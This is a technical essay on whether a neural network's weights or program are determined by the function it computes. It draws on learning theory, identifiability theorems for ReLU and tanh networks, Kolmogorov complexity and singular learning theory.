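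Turing machines can also have redundant states. In *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, Malicki (2021) uses this fact to examine the philosopher Hilary Putnam's proposal that mental states are the internal states of a Turing machine. Malicki proves that every Turing machine has a behaviourally equivalent counterpart whose internal states can all be told apart by behaviour. When two states are equivalent, Malicki redirects the transitions that lead to one so that they lead to the other, and removes a state once nothing leads to it. Malicki concludes that mental states reduce to behaviour if we rely on Putnam's proposal alone, and that behaviour cannot show whether the original machine or its counterpart is the right model of the mind.

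This depends on a broad definition of behaviour. Malicki's observer sees the whole tape and the position of the machine's reading head at every step. To this observer, a machine that writes a running count on its tape would look different from one that writes a running exclusive-or, although both print the same answer. The theorem gives no way to recover the intermediate steps from final answers alone.

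### Learning in the limit

So far the function has been known from the start. In learning in the limit, a learner receives it one value at a time, *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on, and guesses a program after each value. Theorists judge the whole infinite sequence of guesses and distinguish two kinds of success.

- In explanatory identification, or EX, the learner eventually settles on one program and never changes it again, and that program computes *f*.
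- In behaviourally correct identification, or BC, every guess from some point on computes *f*, but the guesses may go on changing from one correct program to another.

*One-Sided Error Probabilistic Inductive Inference and Reliable Frequency Identification* (Kinber and Zeugmann, 1991) traces EX to a 1965 paper by E. Mark Gold and BC to a 1974 paper by Jānis Bārzdiņš. A learner identifies a class of functions if it succeeds on every function in the class. According to *Strong Separation of Learning Classes*, in the EX sense some learner can identify all polynomials with natural-number coefficients, but none can identify all computable functions. For polynomials, the learner can guess the polynomial of lowest degree that passes through the values so far. Given 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, it guesses 1, then *x* + 1, then *x*² + 1, and keeps that last guess.

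The learner may be unable to detect that it has finished. For example, a learner can identify every function that is 0 except at finitely many inputs by guessing "the values so far, and then zeros forever", provided it changes its guess only when a value proves it wrong. The guess becomes permanent after the last non-zero value, but no finite amount of data shows that this value was the last. More generally, there may be no algorithm for telling whether or when a learner has converged (Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle, 1994, *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*).

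A learner can have good reason to keep replacing correct programs. Suppose one learner settles on a program that is wrong at three inputs. A second learner could take each of the first learner's guesses and add a list of all the values seen so far. The combined program looks up its input in the list and runs the original program only if the input is missing. Once the list covers the three errors, every guess is correct, but the program keeps changing because each new value lengthens the list. The second learner keeps adding values because it doesn't know whether any errors remain.

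### Why BC is strictly more powerful

Any learner that succeeds in the EX sense also succeeds in the BC sense. The converse is false, because there is a class of functions that one learner can identify in the BC sense but no learner can identify in the EX sense. Kinber and Zeugmann credit Bārzdiņš with the first proof of this, in 1974. John Case and Carl Smith proved it again in 1983, as part of a hierarchy that also includes criteria weaker than BC.

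In their proof, Case and Smith number all programs, so a function's values can also serve as program numbers. The class consists of every computable function whose values, from some point on, are all numbers of programs for that same function. A learner can BC-identify the class by always guessing the program whose number is the latest value it has seen.

Now take any learner M that tries to identify this class in the EX sense. We can assume that M gives a guess for every finite list of values; *Theory LIM_BC*, a version of the proof that a computer has checked, relies on a lemma for this. A trap for M builds a main function, a stretch at a time:

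1. Take two new programs, *a* and *b*. Both begin by printing the values of the main function fixed so far. After that, *a* prints its own number over and over, and *b* does the same with its own number.
2. After each new value, check whether M has changed its guess on either list.
3. If M has changed its guess on the list from *a*, add that list's new values to the main function, let *a* copy the main function from then on, and discard *b*. If the change came on the list from *b*, do the same with the roles exchanged. Then return to step 1.

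Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some programs can print their own numbers, and a later theorem by Case covers infinite families of programs that use one another's numbers.

If this goes on forever, every value of the main function is the number of some program that the construction kept, and each of those programs computes the main function. The main function is therefore in the class, but M changes its guess on it infinitely often.

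Otherwise some round never finishes. Then *a* and *b* each compute a function that ends in the program's own number repeated forever. These functions are different, and both are in the class. But M settles on the same program for both, and that program can be right for at most one of them. So every learner fails on some function in the class. In *Theory LIM_BC*, the same two cases give a set of one or two functions for each learner, and together these sets form a class that no EX learner can identify.

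*Robust behaviorally correct learning* (Jain, 1999) gives evidence that the gap between BC and EX learning is not an artefact of functions whose values encode their own programs. A good way to test this is to transform the functions in ways that destroy the encoded programs, then check whether the difference in learning power remains. Jain proves that some class of functions stays learnable in the BC sense under all such transformations but is not learnable in the EX sense. Passing this test is informative because several other differences between learning criteria fail it.

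The gap depends on program equivalence being undecidable. If an algorithm could decide it, a BC learner could keep its current program until a new guess computed a different function. Once its guesses were all correct, it would never switch again, so it would also succeed in the EX sense. A BC learner that guesses only finite automata can do this, because equivalence between automata is decidable. It could instead reduce each guess to the smallest equivalent automaton and name the states in a standard order, so that its guesses would eventually be identical.

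The theorem shows that predictions can settle while the program behind them keeps changing, and that for some classes of functions no computable learner can avoid this. It doesn't show that the changes are deep, because EX counts any change in the program's text, even an extra line of padding. It also has little to do with the inside of the learner, because the two criteria apply to the programs it puts forward. The successful BC learner in the proof only repeats the last number it saw.

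EX identification, despite its name, doesn't recover the program that produced the data either. Any program that computes the function counts as a success, so different learners can settle on different programs for the same function.

The separation doesn't carry over directly to the training of a neural network. The weights may keep changing after the outputs stop changing, which looks like BC identification. But a network of fixed size that stores its weights to limited precision has only finitely many possible settings. If its inputs are also limited in length, someone could in principle compare any two settings on every input. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation, not undecidability. Training also ends, which leaves one setting of the weights even if further training would have changed it.

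## From a function to the weights of a network

In a general-purpose programming language, infinitely many programs can compute the same function. A neural network with a fixed architecture is a much narrower kind of program, because only its weights can vary. For some networks, mathematicians have proved that the function determines the weights, apart from a short list of changes that leave the function the same. The pessimist's second premise, that the function does not fix the program, is therefore false for these networks if "program" means the weights.

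The simplest such network has one layer of hidden units between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum, *z*. The output is the sum of the results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. In a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the activation function is max(0, *z*), which keeps positive values of *z* and replaces negative ones with 0.

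### Changes that leave the function intact

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes only their order. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the network computes the same function in all of them.

ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing the network's function. Stock and Gribonval (2021) show in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* that a unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by a positive number *c* if its outgoing weights are divided by *c*. For example, if a unit has incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3, scaling with *c* = 4 changes these to 8, −4 and 3/4.

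| Input *x* | max(0, 2*x* − 1) | Times 3 | max(0, 8*x* − 4) | Times 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The scaled unit's value is four times as large, and its smaller outgoing weight cancels the difference. A negative *c* would not work, because with *c* = −4, for example, the unit would switch on below *x* = 1/2 instead of above it.

The graph of the function is flat up to *x* = 1/2 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the bend gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight, and the slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. Incoming and outgoing weights of 2 and 3 therefore produce the same graph as weights of 8 and 3/4, as long as the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight stays the same.

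Duplicate units add more freedom. If the network has two copies of the unit with incoming weight 2 and bias −1, their outgoing weights can be any two numbers that add up to 3, such as 1 and 2, or 10 and −7. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values. Such spare units are a network's version of padding, and an investigator who finds them can merge the copies and delete the idle units.

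### Networks whose function fixes their weights

The first uniqueness theorems concern the activation function tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Scaling does not preserve the function of a tanh network, but reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights and its bias does, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). In 1992 Héctor Sussmann showed that if a network has one hidden layer of tanh units and no smaller network computes the same function, the only changes to its weights that preserve the function are reordering the units and flipping their signs. With three hidden units, there are 6 orders and 8 choices of sign, so 48 settings of the weights compute the same function. The result resembles the one for finite automata, where the smallest machine is unique up to the names of its states.

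Charles Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks in 1994. He showed that, under a few conditions that exclude only exceptional weights, two such networks that compute the same function have the same architecture, and the same weights up to reordering and sign flips (summarised in Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*).

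ReLU networks are harder, because they can have what *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls hidden symmetries, which reordering and scaling do not account for. For example, three units can produce a tent-shaped function:

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − 2 max(0, *x* − 1) + max(0, *x* − 2)

It is 0 up to *x* = 0, rises to 1 at *x* = 1, falls back to 0 at *x* = 2 and stays there. Now reverse the sign of every incoming weight and bias:

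*g*(*x*) = max(0, −*x*) − 2 max(0, 1 − *x*) + max(0, 2 − *x*)

*g* is the same tent as *f*. At *x* = 1/2, for instance, *f* gives 1/2 − 0 + 0 and *g* gives 0 − 1 + 3/2, which both equal 1/2. But each unit in *g* is on exactly where its counterpart in *f* is off, so a description of what makes one respond would be wrong for the other. Neither network has a spare unit, since the tent has three bends and each unit supplies one.

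The functions *f* and *g* are equal only because the weights balance exactly. Reversing a unit's signs replaces max(0, *z*) with max(0, −*z*), which is smaller by *z*, and here the differences cancel because *x* − 2(*x* − 1) + (*x* − 2) = 0. If the first outgoing weight were 1.01 instead of 1, *f* and *g* would differ by 0.01*x*. Theorems about ReLU networks therefore often exclude such coincidences by covering only generic weights, meaning all weights outside a thin exceptional set.

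Researchers recover ReLU weights from the places where the function's slope changes. With two inputs, these places are lines, like creases in a folded sheet of paper. A unit in the first hidden layer makes a straight crease. A unit in a later layer receives inputs that are already creased, so its crease usually bends where it crosses an earlier one. In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned this into a procedure for reconstructing a network, provided the creases of units in neighbouring layers cross and all the creases remain visible in the output. That year Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that when no layer is wider than the one before it, some functions can be produced by only one generic setting of the weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues gave conditions under which knowing the function on only part of the input space is enough to determine the weights.

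### What "most" means in the 2026 theorem

These ReLU results are weaker than they sound, because each rules out only some alternative networks. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) point out in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that Rolnick and Kording's procedure shows only that no other network with suitably crossing, visible creases computes the same function, so a network without such creases still might. Phuong and Lampert's theorem rules out alternatives with generic weights but not those with exceptional weights.

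In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar proved a theorem about fully connected ReLU networks of any depth with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. For every such architecture, there is an open set of weight settings that the network's function determines up to reordering and scaling. No other setting in the same architecture computes the same function, apart from these reordered and rescaled versions. "Open" means that if a setting is in the set, so are all settings close enough to it.

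1. For generic weights, the pattern of creases depends only on the function. Where a bent crease crosses a straight one, the bent crease must come from a later layer. The function therefore reveals which units come before which.
2. If the creases of neighbouring layers cross and stay visible, Rolnick and Kording's procedure recovers the weights, except that it cannot tell on which side of its crease a unit in the last hidden layer is on. The tent shows this ambiguity. Generic weights rule out the balance that it needs.
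3. Grillo and Montúfar then construct a network that meets these conditions. They add one layer at a time, choosing nearly parallel creases that all cross those of the layer before. At least one unit in each layer stays on for every input in the region they use, because a layer that switched off completely would hide the earlier creases. Small changes to the weights preserve all of this, which gives an open set.
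4. Exceptional weights might still produce some of the same functions. But they form a set of lower dimension, so they produce too few functions to cover the whole open set. Removing the overlap leaves an open set with no rivals at all.

Step 1 has to exclude exceptional weights. Grillo and Montúfar give a two-input function whose creases are three rays from one point, and three networks that compute it. Each network produces a different ray in its first layer and the other two in its second, so the function doesn't determine which ray the first layer produces.

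"Most" in the title refers to architectures. The theorem does not show that most weights in an architecture are identifiable, and Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open question. The set cannot include all weights. Outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit in the next layer is always off if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, and small changes to those weights do not affect the function. If the earlier layer has two units and the signs are random, this happens to a given unit one time in eight.

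Deleting dead units would not solve the problem either. For many architectures, Grillo and Montúfar also find an open set of weights that can't be determined from the function they compute, even though no smaller version of the network could compute that function. Knowing that a trained network has a suitable architecture is therefore not enough to tell whether its weights are identifiable.

### How far the theorems reach

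An outside observer may not know the architecture, but Grillo and Montúfar compare only networks with the same layers and widths, as do Bona-Pellissier and colleagues. If the width is unknown, the function can't determine the network, because adding an idle unit changes the network but not the function. Fefferman's theorem recovers the architecture, but its conditions have to exclude networks with idle units. The ReLU theorems also concern plain layered networks, whereas language models are transformers, whose symmetries researchers have only begun to classify.

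The theorems also require the functions to be exactly equal. A tent 0.01 high and 0.0002 wide is very close to the zero function, but its sides have a slope of 100, so the weights that produce it cannot all be small. Making the tent lower and much narrower brings the function closer to zero while the weights grow without limit. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report a general result of this kind for networks of any depth with at least three units in the first hidden layer. An observer who has measured a function to within a small error may therefore infer weights that are far from the true ones.

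The most serious limit concerns the inputs. The main theorems assume that the observer knows the outputs over a continuous region, and many real inputs are discrete. Exclusive-or, which is the parity of two bits, shows how much this matters. Two small ReLU networks compute it:

- The comparing network outputs max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), the distance between the inputs.
- The counting network outputs max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2 max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which adds the inputs and subtracts twice any excess over 1.

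Both networks give 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. No reordering or scaling turns one into the other, so knowing the whole function on bits does not determine the weights. On the input (1/2, 1/2), the comparing network gives 0 and the counting network gives 1, but nobody outside the system can test this if it accepts only bits. Likewise, a user of a language model cannot type a token halfway between two others.

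Training can produce such differences. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on exclusive-or from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions. The solutions fell into two families that solve the task with different functions over continuous inputs.

Stock and Gribonval give conditions under which the outputs on a well-chosen finite set of inputs distinguish a deep ReLU network's weights from all nearby weights, apart from scaling. This result does not rule out very different weights that fit the same outputs. They also describe an attack in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a remote model's weights, to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, by sending it carefully chosen inputs. Someone who can only query a small network that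 accepts any numbers as input may therefore still be able to recover its weights.

### Linear networks and their hidden states

Grillo and Montúfar's theorem leaves some weights undetermined, including those of pairs of units that never switch off. If a unit receives only non-negative inputs and its weights and bias are positive, its sum *z* is always positive, so max(0, *z*) equals *z*. The weights of two such units can be changed so that each outputs a mixture of their original values, and the next layer's weights can be changed to undo the mixing, so the function stays the same.

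In a deep linear network, which has no activation function at all, the whole hidden layer has this freedom. With two layers of weights, the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices. For any invertible matrix *G*,

*W*₂*W*₁ = (*W*₂*G*⁻¹)(*GW*₁).

Suppose the network adds two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The first version stores *x*₁ in one hidden unit and *x*₂ in the other, and its output adds them. The second stores *x*₁ + *x*₂ in one unit and *x*₂ in the other, and its output copies the stored sum. A suitable *G* turns one version into the other. Their outputs always agree, although the first computes the sum at the output and the second computes it in the hidden layer.

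In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every pair of matrices that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. They compared hidden states using a similarity matrix, which records their inner product for each pair of inputs. Neuroscientists use such matrices to compare brains with artificial networks. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have similarity 0 in the version that stores the inputs separately. In the version that stores the sum, their hidden states are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their similarity is 1.

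The weights can vary greatly without changing the function. Braun and colleagues chose weights so that the hidden states for a set of items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. Networks with different functions can also have identical hidden states, because the networks may differ only in *W*₂. Comparing hidden states is therefore a poor way to tell whether two networks compute the same function.

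Something other than performance has to narrow the choice of weights. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) note in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* that weights with the same behaviour have the same prediction error. Accuracy on new data therefore can't favour one set over another. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't narrow the choice either. The extra error from such noise depends on the size of the product *W*₂*W*₁, which *G* leaves unchanged.

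Noise in the weights does help. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²,

where *X* holds the inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. *G* can change this quantity. For the adding network with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both versions above score 4. The lowest possible score is about 2.83. To reach it, the network must store only the sum, multiplied by about 0.84, and multiply it by about 1.19 at the output. The separate value of *x*₂ disappears because the task doesn't need it.

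Braun and colleagues prove in general that minimising this error fixes the similarity matrix. The hidden states can still be rotated or reflected, so the adding network may keep its sum in one unit or spread it over both. Choosing the smallest weights also fixes a similarity matrix, but generally a different one. The two matrices are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The extra constraint therefore determines part of the answer, so an investigator needs independent reasons to think it applies to the network being studied.

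Networks with an activation function have less freedom to vary without changing the function they compute, though spare units restore some of it. Theiss and colleagues show that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes affects hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or scaling the units' signals. With enough spare units, networks that compute the same function can have almost uncorrelated similarity matrices. Under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm again makes the similarity matrix unique.

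### Knowing the weights and knowing the algorithm

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues argue that interpreting a network's layers is more meaningful when the network's function determines its weights. Otherwise, an explanation of the hidden layer might describe only one of several unrelated ways the same architecture could compute the function. Networks whose weights are determined by their function are an exception to the pessimist's second premise, although nobody has shown that large trained networks are among them.

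Even when the weights are unique, they correspond only to the binary in Olah's comparison with a compiled program. An investigator who knows every weight of the comparing network for exclusive-or could say that it measures the distance between two numbers. They could also say that one unit detects the input 10, the other detects 01, and the output shows whether either has fired. Both descriptions are correct when the inputs are bits, and the weights give no reason to prefer one.

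Networks with different weights can also run the same algorithm. If the counting network's first unit is scaled by 4, it stores 0, 4 or 8 instead of 0, 1 or 2. Dividing the next weight by 4 cancels the change, so the network still counts the ones. An explanation has to treat a 4 in the scaled network and a 1 in the original as the same count, which requires a rule for translating a network's states into the variables of an algorithm. An investigator who has recovered all the weights still has to find that rule.

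## Whether simplicity or training selects one program

Learners are biased towards some of the programs that fit their data. A synthesiser may return the shortest candidate, and neural network training may reach some solutions far more often than others. This suggests a reply to the pessimist's second premise, that a function does not fix the program. An investigator who knows the learner's inductive bias may be able to work out which program it learned. This works only if the bias distinguishes between programs that compute the same function, and if real training follows that bias.

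### Shortest programs and their languages

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, named after Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string *x* and a programming language *U*,

*K*ᵤ(*x*) = the length of the shortest program in *U* that prints *x*.

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, but most million-bit strings have no program much shorter than themselves. The complexity of a function is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can compute these lengths in every case, because none can always decide whether a short candidate program will halt.

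The length also depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits how much: for any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter for *V* written in *U*. Putting it in front of any *V* program gives a *U* program with the same output, longer by the length of the interpreter. The other direction uses an interpreter for *U* written in *V*, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

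So if *x* is simpler than *y* by more than 2*c* in one language, it is also simpler in the other. If the interpreters are 10,000 bits long, the languages can disagree about which is simpler unless the difference is more than 20,000 bits.

Which program for parity is shorter depends on the language. In Python, with the bits in a list `b`, the counting program is `sum(b)%2`, which has 8 characters. Combining the bits by exclusive-or takes 13, `reduce(xor,b)`, even without the lines that import `reduce` and `xor`. In APL, which has one-symbol operations on whole lists, the counting program is `2|+/b`, with 5 characters, and the exclusive-or program is `≠/b`, with 3. A learner that chose the shorter program would therefore count in Python and use exclusive-or in APL. Someone could also design a language in which any program they chose was a single symbol.

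This doesn't contradict the invariance theorem, which compares an object's complexity in different languages. Parity is one function with one complexity in each language, and the theorem doesn't determine which program for parity is the shortest.

### Choosing a function and choosing a program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on program length. In a simple version, every program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ. The learner discards programs that contradict the data and predicts by a weighted vote among the rest. No computer can carry this out exactly, but the ideal learner's total prediction loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on how complex that predictor is.

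The guarantee is about predictions. The vote adds the weights of all programs that make the same prediction, so the learner does not need to select either the running exclusive-or or the count.

Suppose two programs compute the same function and one is 5 bits shorter. The prior gives the shorter one 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the other. Any example that contradicts one also contradicts the other, so after a million examples the odds are still 32 to 1. If the programs computed different functions, a single example could eliminate the shorter one. Data can therefore change a learner's preference among functions, but the prior alone determines its preference among programs that compute the same function.

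A network's success on new inputs is therefore some evidence about which functions its training favours, but not about which programs.

An investigator who knew that a learner always returned the shortest Python program for a given behaviour could infer a great deal about which program it chose, except when several tied for shortest. But neural network training doesn't measure program length, so a bias towards one program would have to come from something else.

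### Degenerate solutions

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a candidate. It applies to learners with continuous parameters, such as weights, and ranks solutions by how degenerate they are, meaning how far the parameters can move with little effect on the outputs. The theory assumes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings (the prior) and updates it on the data to get a new distribution (the posterior).

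Suppose a learner has one parameter, *w*, and predicts perfectly when *w* = 0. As *w* moves away from 0, the average loss might rise as *w*² or, more slowly at first, as *w*⁴. A sample of *n* examples can barely distinguish settings whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the best. When *n* is 10,000, those settings run from −0.01 to 0.01 if the loss rises as *w*², and from −0.1 to 0.1 if it rises as *w*⁴. If a learner had one solution of each kind and an even prior, the flatter one would get roughly ten times as much posterior probability, although both predict perfectly.

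In general, the range of such settings shrinks in proportion to *n*^−λ, sometimes multiplied by a factor that changes more slowly. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is lower when the loss is more degenerate. It is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴. If the loss rises as the sum of the squares of *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2, and a parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

The free energy of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of its posterior probability, before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Watanabe showed that, under some technical conditions, its leading terms are

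*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the loss per example at the region's best setting. Regions with lower free energy get more posterior probability.

If two solutions have the same loss but their values of λ differ by 1, then with 10,000 examples their free energies differ by log 10,000, or about 9.21. The odds in favour of the lower λ are therefore e^9.21, or 10,000 to 1. A difference of 1/2 would give odds of 100 to 1. These odds grow with the data, even if the two solutions give identical outputs, whereas the odds in the program-length example stay at 32 to 1. They grow because more examples make nearby settings that produce mistakes less probable, and a degenerate solution has fewer such neighbours.

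The figure of 10,000 to 1 is approximate, because the formula omits terms that grow more slowly than log *n* or don't grow at all. If the omitted terms differed by 3, the odds would change by a factor of about 20. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) expect some of these terms to be significant for program synthesis in particular.

The two terms in the formula can also favour different programs. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, describe how a simpler program that fits worse can have the lower free energy when examples are few. Suppose the simpler program's loss is higher by 0.01 and its λ is lower by 2. With 100 examples, the higher loss adds 1 to its free energy and the lower λ subtracts 9.21, so it is favoured by odds of about 3,700 to 1. The better-fitting program becomes the more probable one at about 1,460 examples. To predict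 the outcome, an investigator would need to know how much data the learner had, as well as its bias.

### Turing machines with read errors

A Turing machine's program is a table with a row for each combination of the symbol the machine reads and the state it is in. The row gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. To apply this theory to programs, Clift and colleagues had to give them continuous parameters, so they replaced each entry with a probability distribution over the possible entries. A universal machine, which can run any such table, draws a fresh sample every time it looks up an entry. An ordinary program is a point where every entry is certain, and nearby points are the same program with a small chance of misreading an entry.

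With three symbols and two states, the table has six rows. Each row needs two numbers for the distribution over symbols, one for the distribution over states and two for the distribution over directions, so the space has 30 dimensions. In one test problem, a machine with a table of this size must accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A and reject it otherwise.

They prove that a small program guarantees a low λ. If the table has room for *N* symbols and *M* states, and some correct program uses only *N*′ symbols and *M*′ states, then the lowest λ among the solutions is at most

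½(*M* + *N*) *M*′*N*′.

For a table with room for ten symbols and ten states, the space has 2,000 dimensions, and the general limit on λ is half of that, 1,000. A correct program with three symbols and two states lowers the limit to 60, because the rows it never uses can contain anything. The theorem doesn't show that a program with a low λ must be small.

Clift and colleagues also sampled from the posterior to estimate λ for the problem of finding an A. Their estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the settings. If all 30 dimensions had mattered independently, λ would have been 15. They present their estimates as rough figures from short runs.

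λ depends on how well a program tolerates errors as well as on its size. Suppose a program looks up one entry, misreads it with probability *w*, and gives the wrong answer whenever it does. In Murfet and Troiani's model, the excess loss near a correct program behaves like the square of the error probability, which here is *w*², so λ is 1/2. A second program looks up the same entry three times and takes a majority vote. It errs with probability 3*w*² − 2*w*³, so its excess loss behaves like 9*w*⁴ and λ is 1/4. Both programs compute the same function when there are no misreadings, but with 10,000 examples the odds favour the voting program by about 10 to 1, ignoring lower-order terms, even though it would normally be longer.

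Murfet and Troiani prove a general version. If a program can correct any *C* errors of certain allowed kinds, and *d* parameters control those errors, then λ for those parameters is at most *d*/(2(*C* + 1)). For the vote, *C* and *d* are both 1, which gives 1/4. The theorem doesn't cover other errors, such as a misreading at the program's last step, which nothing can correct, so it doesn't show that adding error correction lowers λ over the whole space.

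Their main theorem covers the shape of the loss around any correct program. They work with a polynomial, *H*, that has the same λ as the loss, and show how to calculate each of its coefficients by counting the patterns of misreadings that make the program's answer wrong. To second order, the formula is

½ ∂²*H*/∂*w*ᵢ∂*w*ⱼ = the average over inputs *x* of *A*ᵢ(*x*)*A*ⱼ(*x*),

where *A*ᵢ(*x*) is the number of ways in which a single misreading of type *i* spoils the answer to *x*.

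They work this out for a machine that looks for an A, running for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. The machine should switch to its "accept" state when it reads an A, and stay there. If it wrongly leaves "accept" at the second step, its answer is wrong on A, AB and AA. If it fails to switch to "accept" on reading an A, its answer is wrong only on BA, because on strings that begin with A it stays in place, reads the A again and can still switch. No string is affected by both errors, so the product of the two errors, averaged over the strings, is 0. Likewise, if a program handles two groups of inputs with separate parts of its code, every such product between the two parts is 0, and the separation is visible in the shape of the loss.

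For this machine, 24 of the 30 types of single misreading never change any of the six answers, and the loss curves to second order in only four independent directions. The local geometry therefore carries information about how the program works, but it is less clear whether it distinguishes between programs for the same function. Murfet and Troiani say that it can, and the vote shows how. But when they compare two different machines that find an A, they examine only one type of misreading, and both machines respond to it identically, with λ equal to 1/2. Programs may also tie exactly, for example when they differ only in the names of their states.

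The choice of language matters here too. Murfet and Troiani say that a different universal machine would give a different geometry, and they think it unreasonable to expect a single correct one. For instance, a universal machine could recognise part of a program and look up that part's result instead of running it, and the part's structure would then not affect the loss. Murfet and Troiani know of no counterpart to the invariance theorem that would limit such differences. Clift and colleagues suggest deliberately changing the universal machine to make programs easier to learn.

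This is less of a problem for someone studying a particular neural network, because the architecture determines how weights produce outputs, so λ has a definite value. But λ isn't a general measure of how simple a program is.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A Bayesian posterior covers all settings at once. The two can give very different answers even with one parameter. Suppose

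*L*(*w*) = (*w* + 1)²(*w* − 1)⁴.

The loss is 0 at *w* = −1, where λ is 1/2, and at *w* = 1, where λ is 1/4. With 10,000 examples and an even prior, the leading terms give odds of 10 to 1 in favour of *w* = 1, and including the constants raises the odds to about 29 to 1.

Gradient descent with small steps always ends on the side of the hill where it began, and the hill peaks at *w* = −1/3. If the starting points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, 7 in 12 runs end at *w* = 1 and 5 in 12 at *w* = −1. More data would move the Bayesian odds further towards *w* = 1 but would not change these proportions.

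A large network has many more directions around a hill, so the example may exaggerate the difference. Adding suitable random noise to each step can also help, because it turns gradient descent into a way of sampling from the posterior. Ordinary training is also noisy, because each step uses only some of the examples, but this is the wrong kind of noise for such sampling, and it fades when the network fits every example.

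Clift and colleagues found their programs by sampling, so their experiments don't test gradient descent. They note that the two methods differ and that gradient descent often fails to find a correct program. They hypothesise that either method may get stuck at a wrong but very degenerate program, because such a program can have lower free energy than any correct one. In Theiss and colleagues' exclusive-or networks, knowing only the task and the architecture would not have been enough to predict which solution a given random start would reach.

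In principle, someone with the starting weights, the training data in its original order and the exact training procedure could repeat the run and get the same final weights. That answer would be unique, but it would consist only of weights, which anyone with the trained network already has.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

Some researchers at AI companies and in interpretability think that gradient training nevertheless does something close to what Solomonoff described. They hypothesize that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs, built from small reusable parts, that explain the data. Solomonoff's method is unworkable in practice because it has to list the candidate programs one by one, which gradient training does not have to do.

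Their best-known evidence is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A small network trained on some of the possible sums in an arithmetic task fits them perfectly, but for a long time does no better than chance on the others. With further training, it starts getting those right too. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs, and found that it represented numbers as positions on circles and added them as angles. Proponents also point to image classifiers in which a detector for dog heads takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts and fur. And they cite a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, in which networks that generalised well from real labels could also memorise random ones. A search that favoured simple programs would do both, since no simple program fits random labels.

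Proponents of the hypothesis say that training favours simple, compositional programs, though nothing in the loss refers to programs. Critics have read the hypothesis as the weaker, trivial claim that networks, like programs, compute functions. There are three reasons to doubt that a preference for simple, compositional programs would select a single program.

Most of the evidence concerns which function a network learns, not which program it uses to compute that function. Before grokking, Nanda's network got most of the unseen pairs wrong, and afterwards it got them right. It computed different functions before and after, so the change doesn't show that training favours adding angles over another program that gets every answer right. The result with random labels has the same limitation.

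Grokking also has a more specific explanation than a general preference for simple programs. Training penalises large weights, and this penalty continues to favour the generalising solution after the network has fitted its training examples. But having small weights is not the same as being a short program, and it is unclear how far this explanation extends to other networks.

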